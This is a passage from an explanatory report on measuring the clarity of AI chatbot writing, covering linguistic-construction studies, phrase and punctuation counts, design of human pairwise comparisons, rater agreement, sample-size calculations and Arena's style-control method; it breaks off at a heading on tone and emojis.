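Clark and colleagues tested 14 models. Nine were large, recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5 from Anthropic; GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol from OpenAI; and GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, whose weights are freely available. The other five were small open models. Two were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one only pretrained and one trained further to follow instructions. Three were versions of Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI: one pretrained, one instruction-following and one reasoning model called Olmo Think.

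In the chat setting, 12 of the models each held ten conversations on everyday topics, such as learning the guitar at 40 or getting a first dog. The two pretrained models didn't take part because they can't hold a conversation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the user, and most conversations ran for 12 replies.

In the coding setting, the nine large models each worked on five real software projects. Clark and colleagues told Sonnet 4.6 to play the user, a project owner who wasn't an expert on the code and would sometimes ask for an explanation in plain terms. This simulated user asked the models to find and fix bugs, then asked follow-up questions. The researchers analysed only the last message a model wrote before handing back to the user, because the notes it wrote while working served a different purpose.

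In the essay setting, each of the 14 models wrote ten essays for each of seven school assignments, 980 in total. The assignments came from a collection of essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, so Clark and colleagues could compare the models with students who had done the same assignments. They kept the 2,934 student essays that had scored 5 or 6 out of 6.

For chat and coding, Clark and colleagues compared the models with human text from film and television subtitles and StackExchange. They also compared the models with Wikipedia. They adjusted the distances between related words for sentence length, because otherwise a model that writes longer sentences would seem to place related words further apart.

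All nine large models used rare word pairs more often than people did, and they more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that usually describe living things. In conversation, most of the models also placed related words farther apart and used more stacked nouns and more object relative clauses without "that".

The essays are the fairest comparison, because people and models wrote on the same assignments. Only the essays have human figures for rare pairs, inanimate subjects and verbs made from nouns. However, the people were school students and nobody asked the models to write like students, so some of the difference may come from the models' larger vocabulary.

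The chat comparison is looser. One model's reply about savings included "money market funds", a stack of three nouns that film characters have little reason to use, but that a person giving the same advice would probably have used too.

### Translating the replies into Japanese and back

To separate wording from subject matter, Clark and colleagues used a translation model to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which produces a paraphrase with roughly the same meaning. For instance, "calendar it" might come back as "put it on the calendar". If a construction becomes less common after the round trip, the text could have expressed much the same content without it.

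In all three settings, rare word pairs and unpredictable wording were less common in the paraphrases than in the original text for almost all of the large models. The same was mostly true of verbs made from nouns, inanimate subjects and object relative clauses without "that". Clauses with "that" tended to be more common in the paraphrases, which fits with the models having a habit of leaving out optional words.

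After the round trip, the large models' chat and coding text also had fewer stacked nouns and shorter distances between related words. In the essays, the distances stayed the same or grew slightly, and stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models. Differences on several other measures were also smaller in the essays. Because the essays were replies to a single request, Clark and colleagues suggest that long conversations may encourage the dense style.

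Translation programs tend to replace unusual wording with common wording, so some of this fall would happen to any text. But the rare-pair and unpredictability effects were small or absent for the small models (both Llama models and the pretrained Olmo model), so translation alone can't explain the larger effects in the newer models. A developer who repeats the method should also run some human writing through the translator as a check.

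Within the Olmo family, the effects were larger in the instruction-following model than in the pretrained model, and larger still in Olmo Think, where they were as large as in the leading commercial models. This suggests that the style comes from training after pretraining, and that a model doesn't have to be very large to acquire it. The comparison doesn't show which part of the later training is responsible. In the chat and essay settings, Olmo Think also ran with a different system prompt from the other models, because its software discarded the one Clark and colleagues had written.

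Anthropic's newest model, Opus 5.5, did better than Opus 5, the model it replaced. Clark and colleagues compared the two on seven measures in each of the three settings, and Opus 5.5 scored lower (better) in 19 of the 21 comparisons. In eight of those, the two models' 95% intervals, the ranges of plausible values, didn't overlap. The others are less certain because each model had only ten chat conversations, five coding sessions and 70 essays. Still, the results are independent evidence for Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 writes more clearly.

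### What follows without a test of readers

Clark and colleagues didn't test any readers. The title of their paper asks why AI-generated language is so hard to understand, but the evidence that these constructions are hard comes from earlier experiments with other texts. Many of those experiments measured how long people took to read sentences written for the experiment, often by tracking the readers' eye movements.

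We can reasonably expect some of those effects in a chatbot's replies, but we can't tell from the study how large they are. An extra fraction of a second spent on an object relative clause would hardly matter to the office manager, but one undefined term could prevent the repair. If both became more common by the same percentage, their counts wouldn't show that undefined terms matter much more.

Clark and colleagues cite research showing that object relative clauses are easier to read when they are common or when it is obvious who is acting on what. "The job you hate" is easy partly because a job can't hate a person. They also point out that readers may get used to the models' style, as the coding assistant users described earlier did.

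So the improvement in Opus 5.5 means its replies contain fewer constructions that tend to slow people down, but not necessarily that the office manager would understand more of what it writes.

### Dashes and sentence length in Claude's replies

Arena, the organisation behind the Chatbot Arena website, published a simpler comparison of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in a post on X on 26 September 2026. According to IT之家's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026), the comparison used replies from August and September that the models wrote at a high reasoning setting. Ten of its 12 writing measures moved in the direction Arena considers an improvement.

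Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente* gives the same main figures:

| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per reply | 453 | 481 |

The shorter sentences would lower the Flesch–Kincaid grade by about 0.8 if the words stayed the same length. According to menow.fr, long words also became slightly less common, which would lower the grade a little more. But the replies grew by 6%, and Opus 5.5 wrote the longest replies of any Opus model in the comparison.

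Much of the change in sentence length may come from punctuation. By these averages, a typical Opus 5 reply had about 37 sentences and ten dashes or semicolons, while a typical Opus 5.5 reply had about 48 sentences and only one such mark. Replacing the missing marks with full stops would account for most of the additional sentences. A reader might find the new version slightly easier to read, but would have just as many ideas to follow.

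People on the site type their own requests, so the two models probably answered different questions. If one model got more requests for long explanations, that alone would make its average reply longer. Arena's figures are useful because they come from real requests, but the firm could make a cleaner comparison by sending both models the same requests.

Counting one punctuation mark can also miss a substitute for it. In *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, a programmer searched his own conversations and found that Opus 5 used double hyphens in code comments where earlier models had used em dashes. A count of em dashes would fall to almost nothing even though readers would still see the same habit.

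### Phrases that models repeat

Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) looks for words and phrases that models overuse. Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026) points out that Graphite is a digital marketing agency. Graphite studied the kind of articles businesses publish online, and its sample contained no chat replies.

For each of 9,974 topics, Graphite compared a human article from before ChatGPT's release with articles by ten models. Every model received the same prompt, which didn't ask it to write like a person or avoid well-known AI habits. Graphite then searched for words, phrases and fill-in-the-blank patterns that a model used at least twice as often as the human writers did. It also set a minimum frequency to exclude one-off phrases.

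Graphite found 2,548 of these in Opus 5.5, compared with 2,666 in Opus 5 and 3,746 in Opus 4. Opus 5.5 used "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers and "dependable" 23 times as often. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5 did, while Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did.

The total gives equal weight to a phrase that is twice as common as in human writing and one that is 116 times as common. This is partly why it can fall by only 4% while another of Graphite's measures improves by 19%. The second measure compares how often a model and the human writers use each word. Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* identifies it as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use every word in the same proportions. The divergence fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. It was 0.109 for OpenAI's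 GPT-6 Astra, slightly higher than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model can choose words in unusual proportions and still write plainly. Graphite also asked Claude Opus 5 to score 1,000 articles from each source from 0 to 100 for "mannered prose", the use of metaphor and flourishes where a direct statement would do. Clubic reports that the scoring was blind to authorship. The human articles averaged 6.65, GPT-6 Astra 7.91, Opus 5.5 10.57 and Opus 5 16.75. Astra was therefore closer to the human writers than Opus 5.5 on this measure, although its word choice was further from theirs. These scores come from one model and need checking against human judgements before anybody relies on them.

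Results from articles may not apply to chat. Opus 5 used 15.2 em dashes per 1,000 words in Arena's chat replies, about five times its rate of 2.92 in Graphite's articles. The firm would therefore learn more from counting phrases in its own assistant's replies than from adopting Graphite's list.

Writing can also be clear without sounding human. The office manager would understand "this matters" at once and might not notice it in a single reply, but it becomes annoying when it turns up every day. Gregory Druck, Graphite's chief AI officer, told Franzen that the study doesn't assess whether more human-sounding writing is better. Graphite has published its articles and lists of phrases, so others can check the counts or use the material to investigate that question.

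### Choosing what to count

A developer should start with the complaint they want to investigate, because each of these measures is good for some complaints and useless for others:

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Excess length | How much longer a reply is than a sufficient one | Whether the reply is true, or whether a short reply is readable |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | Whether sentences and words are long | Whether the reader knows the words, or whether sentences repeat each other |
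| Constructions counted by Clark and colleagues | Whether a model often uses forms that tend to slow readers | How much difficulty they cause in a particular reply |
| Punctuation and sentence length | Whether a visible habit has changed | Whether the new habit is easier to read |
| Recurring phrases | Which expressions a model overuses across many texts | Whether a reader minds them or finds them unclear |

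To find out whether a new model uses more jargon than the old one, the firm could send both models the same 500 past requests, several times each because the wording of replies varies. It already has a list of words that office managers underlined, so a program can count how often those words appear in each model's replies. This measures jargon for the firm's actual readers, which a general readability formula can't do.

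The list won't include terms that first appear in the new model's replies. To find those, the program can look for word pairs that appear in the new replies but not in a large collection of text that office managers read. Most of the pairs will probably be harmless, like "rigid worksheets". The firm can show a few managers the most frequent pairs in their original sentences, ask what each pair means, and add to the list any the managers can't explain.

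## Running a human comparison between two replies

To find out whether office managers prefer a new version of its assistant, the software firm can show people the old and new replies to the same request and ask which is better. Word counts can show that the two versions write differently, but not which one managers prefer. Most of the work is in the preparation, because the result depends on whose requests the firm uses, how it produces the replies, whom it chooses as raters and what it asks them.

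### Three public tests

Three large public tests have made these decisions differently. One is Chatbot Arena, the public voting website.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a test inside an ordinary chat app. Registered users talk to any model they like, and the app occasionally offers them a comparison. If they accept, they see one reply from the model they were already using and one from a competitor, with the models' names hidden. After they vote, the app reveals the names and continues the conversation from the winning reply.

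Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a test in which members of the UK and US public each talk to two anonymous models about whatever matters to them. They then compare the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the interaction went, and trust and ethics, and choose an overall winner. By June 2026, 23,707 people had cast 50,769 votes that named a winner, and the test covered 51 models.

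| | Chatbot Arena | SEAL Showdown | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Visitors to a public website | Registered users of Scale's chat app | People from the UK and US general population |
| Requests | The visitor's own | The user's own, in the middle of a chat | The participant's own |
| What they compare | One exchange or a longer conversation | Two replies to the same message | Two conversations |
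| What they can answer | A winner, "tie" or "both are bad" | A winner, "both good" or "both bad" | Four dimensions and an overall winner |

Scale and Prolific both sell human data, such as the ratings developers use to train and test models, so they benefit when developers value tests like these. A developer could also use such data to tune a model for the test, so Scale does not share the votes behind its ranking and waits 60 days before supplying similar data to outsiders.

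### Choosing the requests

All three tests use the rater's own requests. People who asked a question know what they wanted, and they can often tell whether the answer helped. But each request usually gets only one vote, so nobody can check whether a second rater would have agreed.

If the firm supplies the requests, several raters can judge the same two replies, and an engineer can check the facts beforehand. But the raters then have to imagine needing the answer. An office manager who reads about somebody else's failed backup may not notice that a step is unclear, because they aren't trying to repair a disk themselves.

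The mix of requests can decide the result. In a small test by Chiang and colleagues with an automated judge, GPT-4 beat the open model Llama 2 70B on 97% of requests about programming games in Python but only 53% of requests for film recommendations. A developer could make GPT-4's lead look large or small by changing the proportions of these requests. Scale's users mostly asked general questions, chatted or requested writing, and only 12.4% of their requests involved coding, so its ranking is weak evidence of how well models explain a server fault.

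The software firm should draw requests at random from those its customers have sent, after removing names and other private details. If staff pick the requests, they will tend to remember the unusual ones. The firm also has to decide whether to keep repeated requests. Keeping every question about forgotten passwords shows how the assistant does in a typical week, while keeping one request of each kind shows how it handles the full range of problems.

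The next choice is between comparing single replies and comparing whole conversations. Single replies are easier to compare because both answer the same messages. In a whole conversation, the rater's second question depends on the first answer, so the two conversations soon diverge. The rater may then prefer one model because its conversation happened to be easier. But some faults appear only in conversations, such as a report that assumes the reader remembers an earlier draft. Arena allows longer conversations, but conversations in its early data averaged only 1.3 turns.

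Scale's design is a compromise, since its users compare single replies that may come late in a conversation. One of the two models wrote at least some of the earlier replies, so its new reply may fit better with what came before, or the user may already be tired of its style. Scale includes a term in its statistics to adjust for either effect.

### Producing the replies

Both versions of the assistant should get the same request, server logs, tools and effort setting. If the firm is testing a new system prompt, the prompt should be the only difference. The firm should also use the first reply from each version. If somebody picks the best of five replies from the new version, the ratings will reflect that person's taste as well as the model.

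Identical settings don't always give raters a fair comparison. Scale found that some OpenAI models, including o3, didn't consistently use the formatting its app could display. It showed their replies unchanged, and those models tended to rank lower. Scale could have asked every model for formatted text, which would have shown how well each could write for that app. A firm comparing replies for its own customers has an easier choice, because it can show raters exactly what those customers would see.

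Speed can also influence the vote. Scale displayed both replies as the models produced them and found that users tended to prefer the slower model. It suspects users took the longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, though it says an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. The firm can avoid the problem by generating both replies beforehand and showing them together. That suits a test of writing, but a test of the whole product should keep the delay, since customers will wait too.

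### Hiding the names and mixing the sides

Raters who know which reply comes from the new version may expect it to be better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) says that the model writes more clearly than the company's previous generation and that early testers found it a better collaborator than Sonnet 5. Early testers usually know which model they are trying, and a faster model can be a better collaborator even if it writes no better. A comparison that hid the models' names would be stronger evidence about the writing. A developer could publish the result and the method in the system card, its report on its tests of a new model.

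A reply can reveal which model wrote it by naming the model or its maker. Arena searches conversations for such names and discards the votes from any conversation that contains them. The firm can't hide a recognisable style without changing what it is testing, but it can use raters who are unfamiliar with both versions.

The firm should also randomise which reply appears on the left. Some raters favour the first reply they read, which would give the old version an advantage if it always came first. Afterwards, the firm can check how often the left-hand reply won. A figure far from half suggests that many raters weren't reading both replies carefully.

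### Choosing the raters

Volunteers cost little, and they often care about the answer because they asked the question. But they choose to take part, so they may differ from the people a developer wants to know about. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. Scale verifies its users and limits each to one account, but 89% of them have a college degree and their median age is 31.

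Some volunteers also vote carelessly. Chiang and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tested the method on 25 accounts that had typed things like "hi" a hundred times and on 25 ordinary ones. A cautious setting caught 13 of the bad accounts and wrongly flagged one ordinary account. A looser setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight. The method flags people whose votes are unusual, so it wouldn't catch someone who skims the replies the way most other visitors do.

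Letting users skip a comparison helps keep out people who don't want to vote. Scale offers this option before either reply appears, so users can't skip a comparison because it looks difficult. They can still skip because they are in a hurry, so the votes may underrepresent the people who most want a short reply.

If the firm pays raters, it can choose who takes part. It can recruit office managers who have never run a server, give them instructions and stop using anyone who answers carelessly. But paid raters have less at stake than a volunteer with a real problem, and if the firm pays them for each comparison, they have a reason to rush.

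Experts cost more and may not notice jargon, so the firm should use the engineer only to check facts and let the office managers judge how the replies read.

### Writing the instructions and questions

Raters need to know whose needs they are judging. For the backup request, the firm might write:

> You manage a small office and have never run a server. Read both replies once, at your normal speed. Which would you rather have received?

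These instructions don't mention length or jargon. If the firm told raters that good replies are short, the raters would choose more short replies, and the firm would learn only that they had followed the instructions. Before the main test, the firm should try the wording on a few managers and ask them to explain their choices.

The comparison should also allow ties. Raters who see no difference but have to pick a winner may choose at random, which pulls the win rate towards 50%, or choose the reply with the nicer layout. However, raters can also use a tie to avoid a difficult decision. Prolific found that how readily someone names a winner depends partly on personal habit, which is another reason not to give one person too many comparisons. Separating "both good" from "both bad" is useful because a request that gets many "both bad" votes needs attention whichever version wins.

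The firm has to decide how to count ties before it sees the results. Suppose the new version wins 400 comparisons, the old version wins 300 and 300 are ties. If the firm leaves out the ties, the new version's win rate is 57%. If it counts each tie as half a win for each version, as Scale does, the win rate is 55%.

To learn why a reply won, the firm should ask separately which reply was easier to understand and which was more correct. HUMAINE's results suggest that raters find it hard to judge the two separately. Prolific analysed the answers to its five questions and found that a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation. People mostly had one general opinion of which model was better and repeated it for each question, which psychologists call a halo effect.

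The separate answers did contain some further information. Prolific sorted the votes by how each person's answers fitted together:

| Pattern | Share of votes | Average willingness to use the winner again, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The dimensions favoured the winner, with at most one tie | About 42% | 4.52 |
| Some dimensions favoured the winner and the rest were ties | About 41% | 4.40 |
| At least one dimension favoured the loser | About 17% | 4.27 |

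About one vote in six therefore involved a trade-off, such as choosing the friendlier model even though the other did the task better. The firm would want to know whether the new version was winning votes through such trade-offs.

Because of the halo effect, the firm shouldn't rely on the managers to judge whether a reply is correct. A manager who likes reply D will probably call it correct too. The engineer should judge correctness without knowing which reply the managers preferred.

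### Measuring agreement between raters

If several people judge the same two replies, the firm can see how often they agree. Low agreement may mean that the raters were careless, that the instructions were vague or that people's tastes differ. The firm can look at a few disputed comparisons and ask the raters for their reasons.

Agreement matters most when critics doubt the raters. Surge AI, another company that sells human data, argues that Arena's voters skim for two seconds, don't check facts and reward long, heavily formatted replies. In one example, a voter chose a reply that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. Surge reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

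Surge doesn't explain how it chose or graded those votes. The figure is surprisingly high. If every vote named a winner and Surge also had to pick one, it would have disagreed with about half by choosing at random. Either the votes contained no useful information by Surge's standards, or the sample included many difficult cases or ties.

According to Surge, Arena's leaders accept that voters like length and emojis and say they correct for this statistically. Such a correction can reduce the advantage of a long reply, but it can't show which of two equally long replies is false.

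Chiang and colleagues had earlier tested visitors' votes more directly. They took 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students, serving as experts, judged the same replies without knowing which model wrote them and checked facts with tools such as a search engine. They spent three to five minutes on each comparison. Visitors agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time.

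These figures look high partly because GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than its opponents. Two people who each choose the same model 90% of the time will often agree, even if neither reads the replies. The last column of this table estimates how often the raters would have agreed by chance, given how often each chose GPT-4 Turbo:

| Opponent | Raters | Actual agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
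|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Visitors and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Visitors and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

The estimates count every comparison as a win for one model or the other, so ties would change them. Some raters agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, and one pair agreed slightly less often.

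Cohen's kappa is a standard way to allow for chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. For the two experts on Llama 2 13B, it is (0.898 − 0.791) ÷ (1 − 0.791), or about 0.5. For visitors and expert 1 on the same model, it is just below zero. A test with two models of similar strength would have been more informative, because the raters would have needed to read the replies to agree.

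Visitors and experts still agreed that GPT-4 Turbo was better than Llama 2 13B. Visitors preferred it in 81% of the comparisons, and the experts in 89% and 87%. Votes can therefore be good enough to rank two very different models even if they don't reliably show which reply is better in a particular pair.

Findings from Arena's own researchers also support part of Surge's criticism. Chiang and colleagues say that visitors agreed less with the experts than the experts did with each other, mostly because visitors made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Random mistakes move the win rate towards 50%, but more votes can still reveal the better model. More votes don't help if visitors consistently choose polished replies that contain errors, because they only make the wrong result look more certain.

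### What raters' choices depend on

If Prolific could predict its raters' choices from the text, it would need fewer raters. It tried this with HUMAINE, using measures such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, and quality scores from a language model. Its predictions were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding an LLM judge that read both conversations changed the accuracy by only about one point, even when Prolific also gave the judge the rater's past reasoning.

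Prolific then asked a language model to explain people's past choices. The explanations sounded convincing and suggested new features to measure, such as whether a reply committed to a recommendation. But when Prolific scored those features without revealing which replies had won, using them made Prolific's predictions 1.4 points worse. The firm should be careful with any neat explanation of why its own raters preferred a version.

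The missing 34% may not be noise. Most of the difficulty came from close comparisons, where people may notice things the predictors can't measure, such as whether the advice suited their situation. People may also choose differently from one day to the next. Prolific plans to give the same people the same comparisons twice, which should help separate these explanations.

There is no obvious reason for the 66% to be so close to the 65% of variation explained by the halo effect, though Prolific thinks the match is probably no coincidence. The 66% is the share of predictions that were correct, which would be 50% with random guessing, whereas a factor unrelated to the answers would explain none of their variation.

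Prolific found that demographics explain about 1% of the variation in how much people write in their optional comments, but its headline finding applies that figure to how people judge. Prolific has better evidence for this broader claim in the three voting patterns, whose relationship to demographics was only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Small differences between groups can change a ranking when many models are nearly tied. For example, Claude Opus models ranked three or four places higher among British participants, while DeepSeek models ranked higher in the US by a similar amount.

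The firm still needs to consider what its raters know. HUMAINE recorded participants' age, country, education and ethnicity, which don't show whether someone knows what a retention sweep is. Participants also asked their own questions, so they seldom had to judge an explanation meant for someone with different knowledge.

The public tests found different effects of length. In Scale's data, replies won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than their competitor and 20% when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. Prolific found no advantage for wordier models. The tests used different raters, models and kinds of conversation, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the conflicting results. Neither result necessarily applies to the firm's own customers.

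Prolific reports that voters preferred substance. For every less effective reply that won while being longer or more flattering, about 2.5 effective replies won without being either. An automated judge scored effectiveness, so this doesn't show that voters checked facts. Flattery also had a small effect of its own. Between two equally strong models, a reply one standard deviation more flattering on Prolific's measure would win about 53% of the time.

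Raters' tastes in style vary too. Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, analysed three collections of votes, two of them from Arena. They kept only English questions where the two replies had similar meanings, and left out maths and code. Replies with richer information did better in both Arena collections, but figurative language helped in only one, where each step up on the researchers' scale of figurativeness raised the odds of winning by 58%. This gives some support to the idea that human choices encouraged the punchy style people complain about in Claude.

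Ten daily users of AI in the UK, aged 20 to 30, took part in a second experiment, which measured five personality traits and trust in language models. The participants adjusted the style of replies to three questions until they liked the result. More agreeable people seemed to prefer authoritative replies with less figurative language, while people more open to experience seemed to prefer replies that were more authoritative and more figurative.

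These results are too weak for the firm to use. The researchers had only 162 valid choices with which to look for links between nine styles and six traits. About three of the 54 possible links would look significant by chance. Ten participants also give at most ten different scores for each trait, however many choices each person makes. Chevi and colleagues call the study preliminary and advise caution.

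### Deciding how many comparisons to collect

Suppose the new version wins 55% of 1,000 independent comparisons. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary between samples of that size, is:

√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0157, or about 1.6 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from about 52% to 58%. Because 50% is outside this interval, the firm has reasonable evidence that the new version is better for raters and requests like these.

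To plan a test, the firm should first choose the smallest win rate it would act on, which we can call p. It also needs to decide how likely the test should be to detect a difference of that size. Researchers often aim for 80%, which they call 80% power. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of comparisons is:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
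|---|---|
| 52% | About 4,900 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 190 |

Halving the gap between the win rate and 50% requires about four times as many comparisons. A version with a 52% win rate wins only four more comparisons in every 100 than it loses. The firm may decide that such a small improvement isn't worth 4,900 comparisons.

These calculations assume that every vote is independent. Suppose that the 1,000 votes come from 20 requests, with 50 raters judging the same two replies to each. If the new version gives a confusing answer about the backup, most of the 50 raters will reject it for the same reason. The firm will learn a lot about that answer but much less about how the new version handles other requests.

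The design effect measures how much information this costs. If m is the number of votes per request and r is the correlation between votes on the same request, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With 50 votes per request and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The 1,000 votes are then equivalent to about 170 independent ones. The interval widens to 47.5% to 62.5%, so the firm could no longer rule out that the old version was as good or better.

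The same thing happens when a few raters cast most of the votes, because each person's habits affect many comparisons. If 100 raters judge ten pairs each, again with a correlation of 0.1, the interval is about 51% to 59%. In the public tests, votes are spread across many people. HUMAINE has about two decisive votes per person, and on Scale's site, people with fewer than 20 comparisons each account for 95% of the total.

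For a fixed budget, the firm will usually learn more from 1,000 different requests with one vote each than from 20 requests with 50 votes each. It still needs some repeated judgements to measure how often raters agree, so it could give 50 more requests to several raters and leave those requests out of the win rate.

If the firm has already collected repeated votes, it can estimate the interval by bootstrapping. A program draws requests at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and includes all the votes on each request it draws. It calculates the win rate, then repeats this several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of those win rates. If each rater judged many requests, the program also needs to resample the raters.

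The firm should fix the number of comparisons before it starts. If it checks the result after every 100 votes and stops as soon as 50% falls outside the interval, it has many chances to be misled by a lucky run. It would then declare a winner between two equally good versions much more than 5% of the time.

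## Separating style from substance in the votes

Suppose the software firm's new version wins 60% of 1,000 comparisons, and its replies are usually longer than the old version's. The managers may have chosen it because it explains things better or because a longer reply looks more thorough, and more votes won't show which. To address this problem, Arena has used style control since 2024. This method estimates how models would rank if their replies had the same measured style.

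### From votes to a score for each model

Style control builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a positive number, w, for its strength. When AI model X meets AI model Y, the chance that X wins is its share of their combined strength:

P(X beats Y) = w_X ÷ (w_X + w_Y)

If X has a strength of 1.5 and Y has a strength of 1, X should win 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%, of its comparisons with Y. The odds of a win are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. For X they are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, which is also the ratio of the two strengths, w_X ÷ w_Y.

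Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of each strength, s = ln(w), because this turns the division into a subtraction:

log-odds of X winning = s_X − s_Y

The logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability:

P(X beats Y) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_X − s_Y))

Two equally strong models have log-odds of 0, which is a 50% win rate. Log-odds of 0.405 give 60%, and log-odds of 1 give 73%.

A program finds the model strengths that make the actual votes most probable. It can then predict results for models that have never been compared directly. GPT-4 Turbo's early win rates on Arena were 68% against an older GPT-4 and 90% against Mistral 7B, so the formula predicts that the older GPT-4 would beat Mistral 7B about 81% of the time.

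Leaderboards usually scale the strengths so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

### Adding style to the formula

To add style, the program measures how the two replies differ in each comparison and includes the differences as extra terms:

log-odds of X winning = s_X − s_Y + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …

Here z₁ could be the difference in length, measured in standard deviations and positive when X's reply is longer. The coefficient g₁ is how much the log-odds rise when X's reply is one standard deviation longer and everything else in the formula stays the same. z₂ and g₂ could do the same for list items. The difference s_X − s_Y is the estimated log-odds for two replies with the same measured style.

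The program can estimate g₁ because the same two models appear together in many comparisons, with X's reply longer in some and shorter in others. If X wins more often when its reply is longer, the program attributes the difference to length. It combines the evidence from every pair of models into a single length coefficient.

For the firm's new version, a 60% win rate is log-odds of 0.405. Suppose its replies are one standard deviation longer than the old version's on average, and the length coefficient is 0.25:

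0.405 − 0.25 = 0.155

Log-odds of 0.155 correspond to a win rate of about 54%. By this estimate, well over half of the new version's lead is associated with the length of its replies. The correction helps terse models, so one that wins 45% of its votes with replies one standard deviation shorter than its opponent's would have a corrected win rate of about 51%.

The adjusted figure is also less certain than the original. With 1,000 independent votes, the 95% interval around the raw 60% runs from about 57% to 63%. If the length differences vary around their average by one standard deviation, the interval around the adjusted 54% runs from about 49% to 58%. The firm would know that managers preferred the new version, but not whether they would still prefer it at equal length. If the new version's replies were always longer by the same proportion, the firm couldn't use its votes to separate the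 effect of length from the effect of the other changes.

### Arena's first style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the adjustment in 2024. LMSYS was the research group that ran Chatbot Arena before the project became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. The post begins with people's questions about why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than their own experience suggested.

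LMSYS measured four features: the number of tokens in each reply and the numbers of headers, bold elements and list items. It expressed each difference as a proportion of the total. For length, the formula is:

(length of X − length of Y) ÷ (length of X + length of Y)

An extra 20 tokens matter more in a short reply than in a long one. The formula gives 0.33 for replies of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for replies of 520 and 500. With words in place of tokens, it gives 0.48 for reply B (164 words) against reply A (57 words). LMSYS then normalised the results to make the coefficients comparable.

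The third column of this table converts each coefficient into a win rate, which is how often a model would beat an equally strong opponent if its reply were one standard deviation higher on the corresponding feature alone.

| Feature | Coefficient with all four features | Win rate against an equal | Coefficient with length only or formatting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | 0.267 |
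| List items | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 |
| Bold elements | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 |

Length mattered far more than formatting. When LMSYS left length out (last column), the coefficient for list items was more than three times as large, presumably because replies with lists tend to be long and the list coefficient picked up some of length's effect. The length coefficient may likewise include effects of things LMSYS didn't measure.

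These are some of the changes in overall rank:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The adjustment raised the two Claude models and lowered GPT-4o mini, which explained both parts of the puzzle. On a separate ranking for difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to joint first, Claude 3 Opus from 14th to seventh and GPT-4o mini from fourth to 11th. The post's text also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but with the full adjustment it stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on difficult requests.

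Some of these changes in rank look larger than they are. Arena lets models share a rank when their scores are too close to separate, and five models shared sixth place before the adjustment, so a modest change in score could move one of them past several others. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rank rose, fell or stayed the same depending on which features LMSYS included in the adjustment, so there is no single "style-free" rank.

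### Tone and emojis

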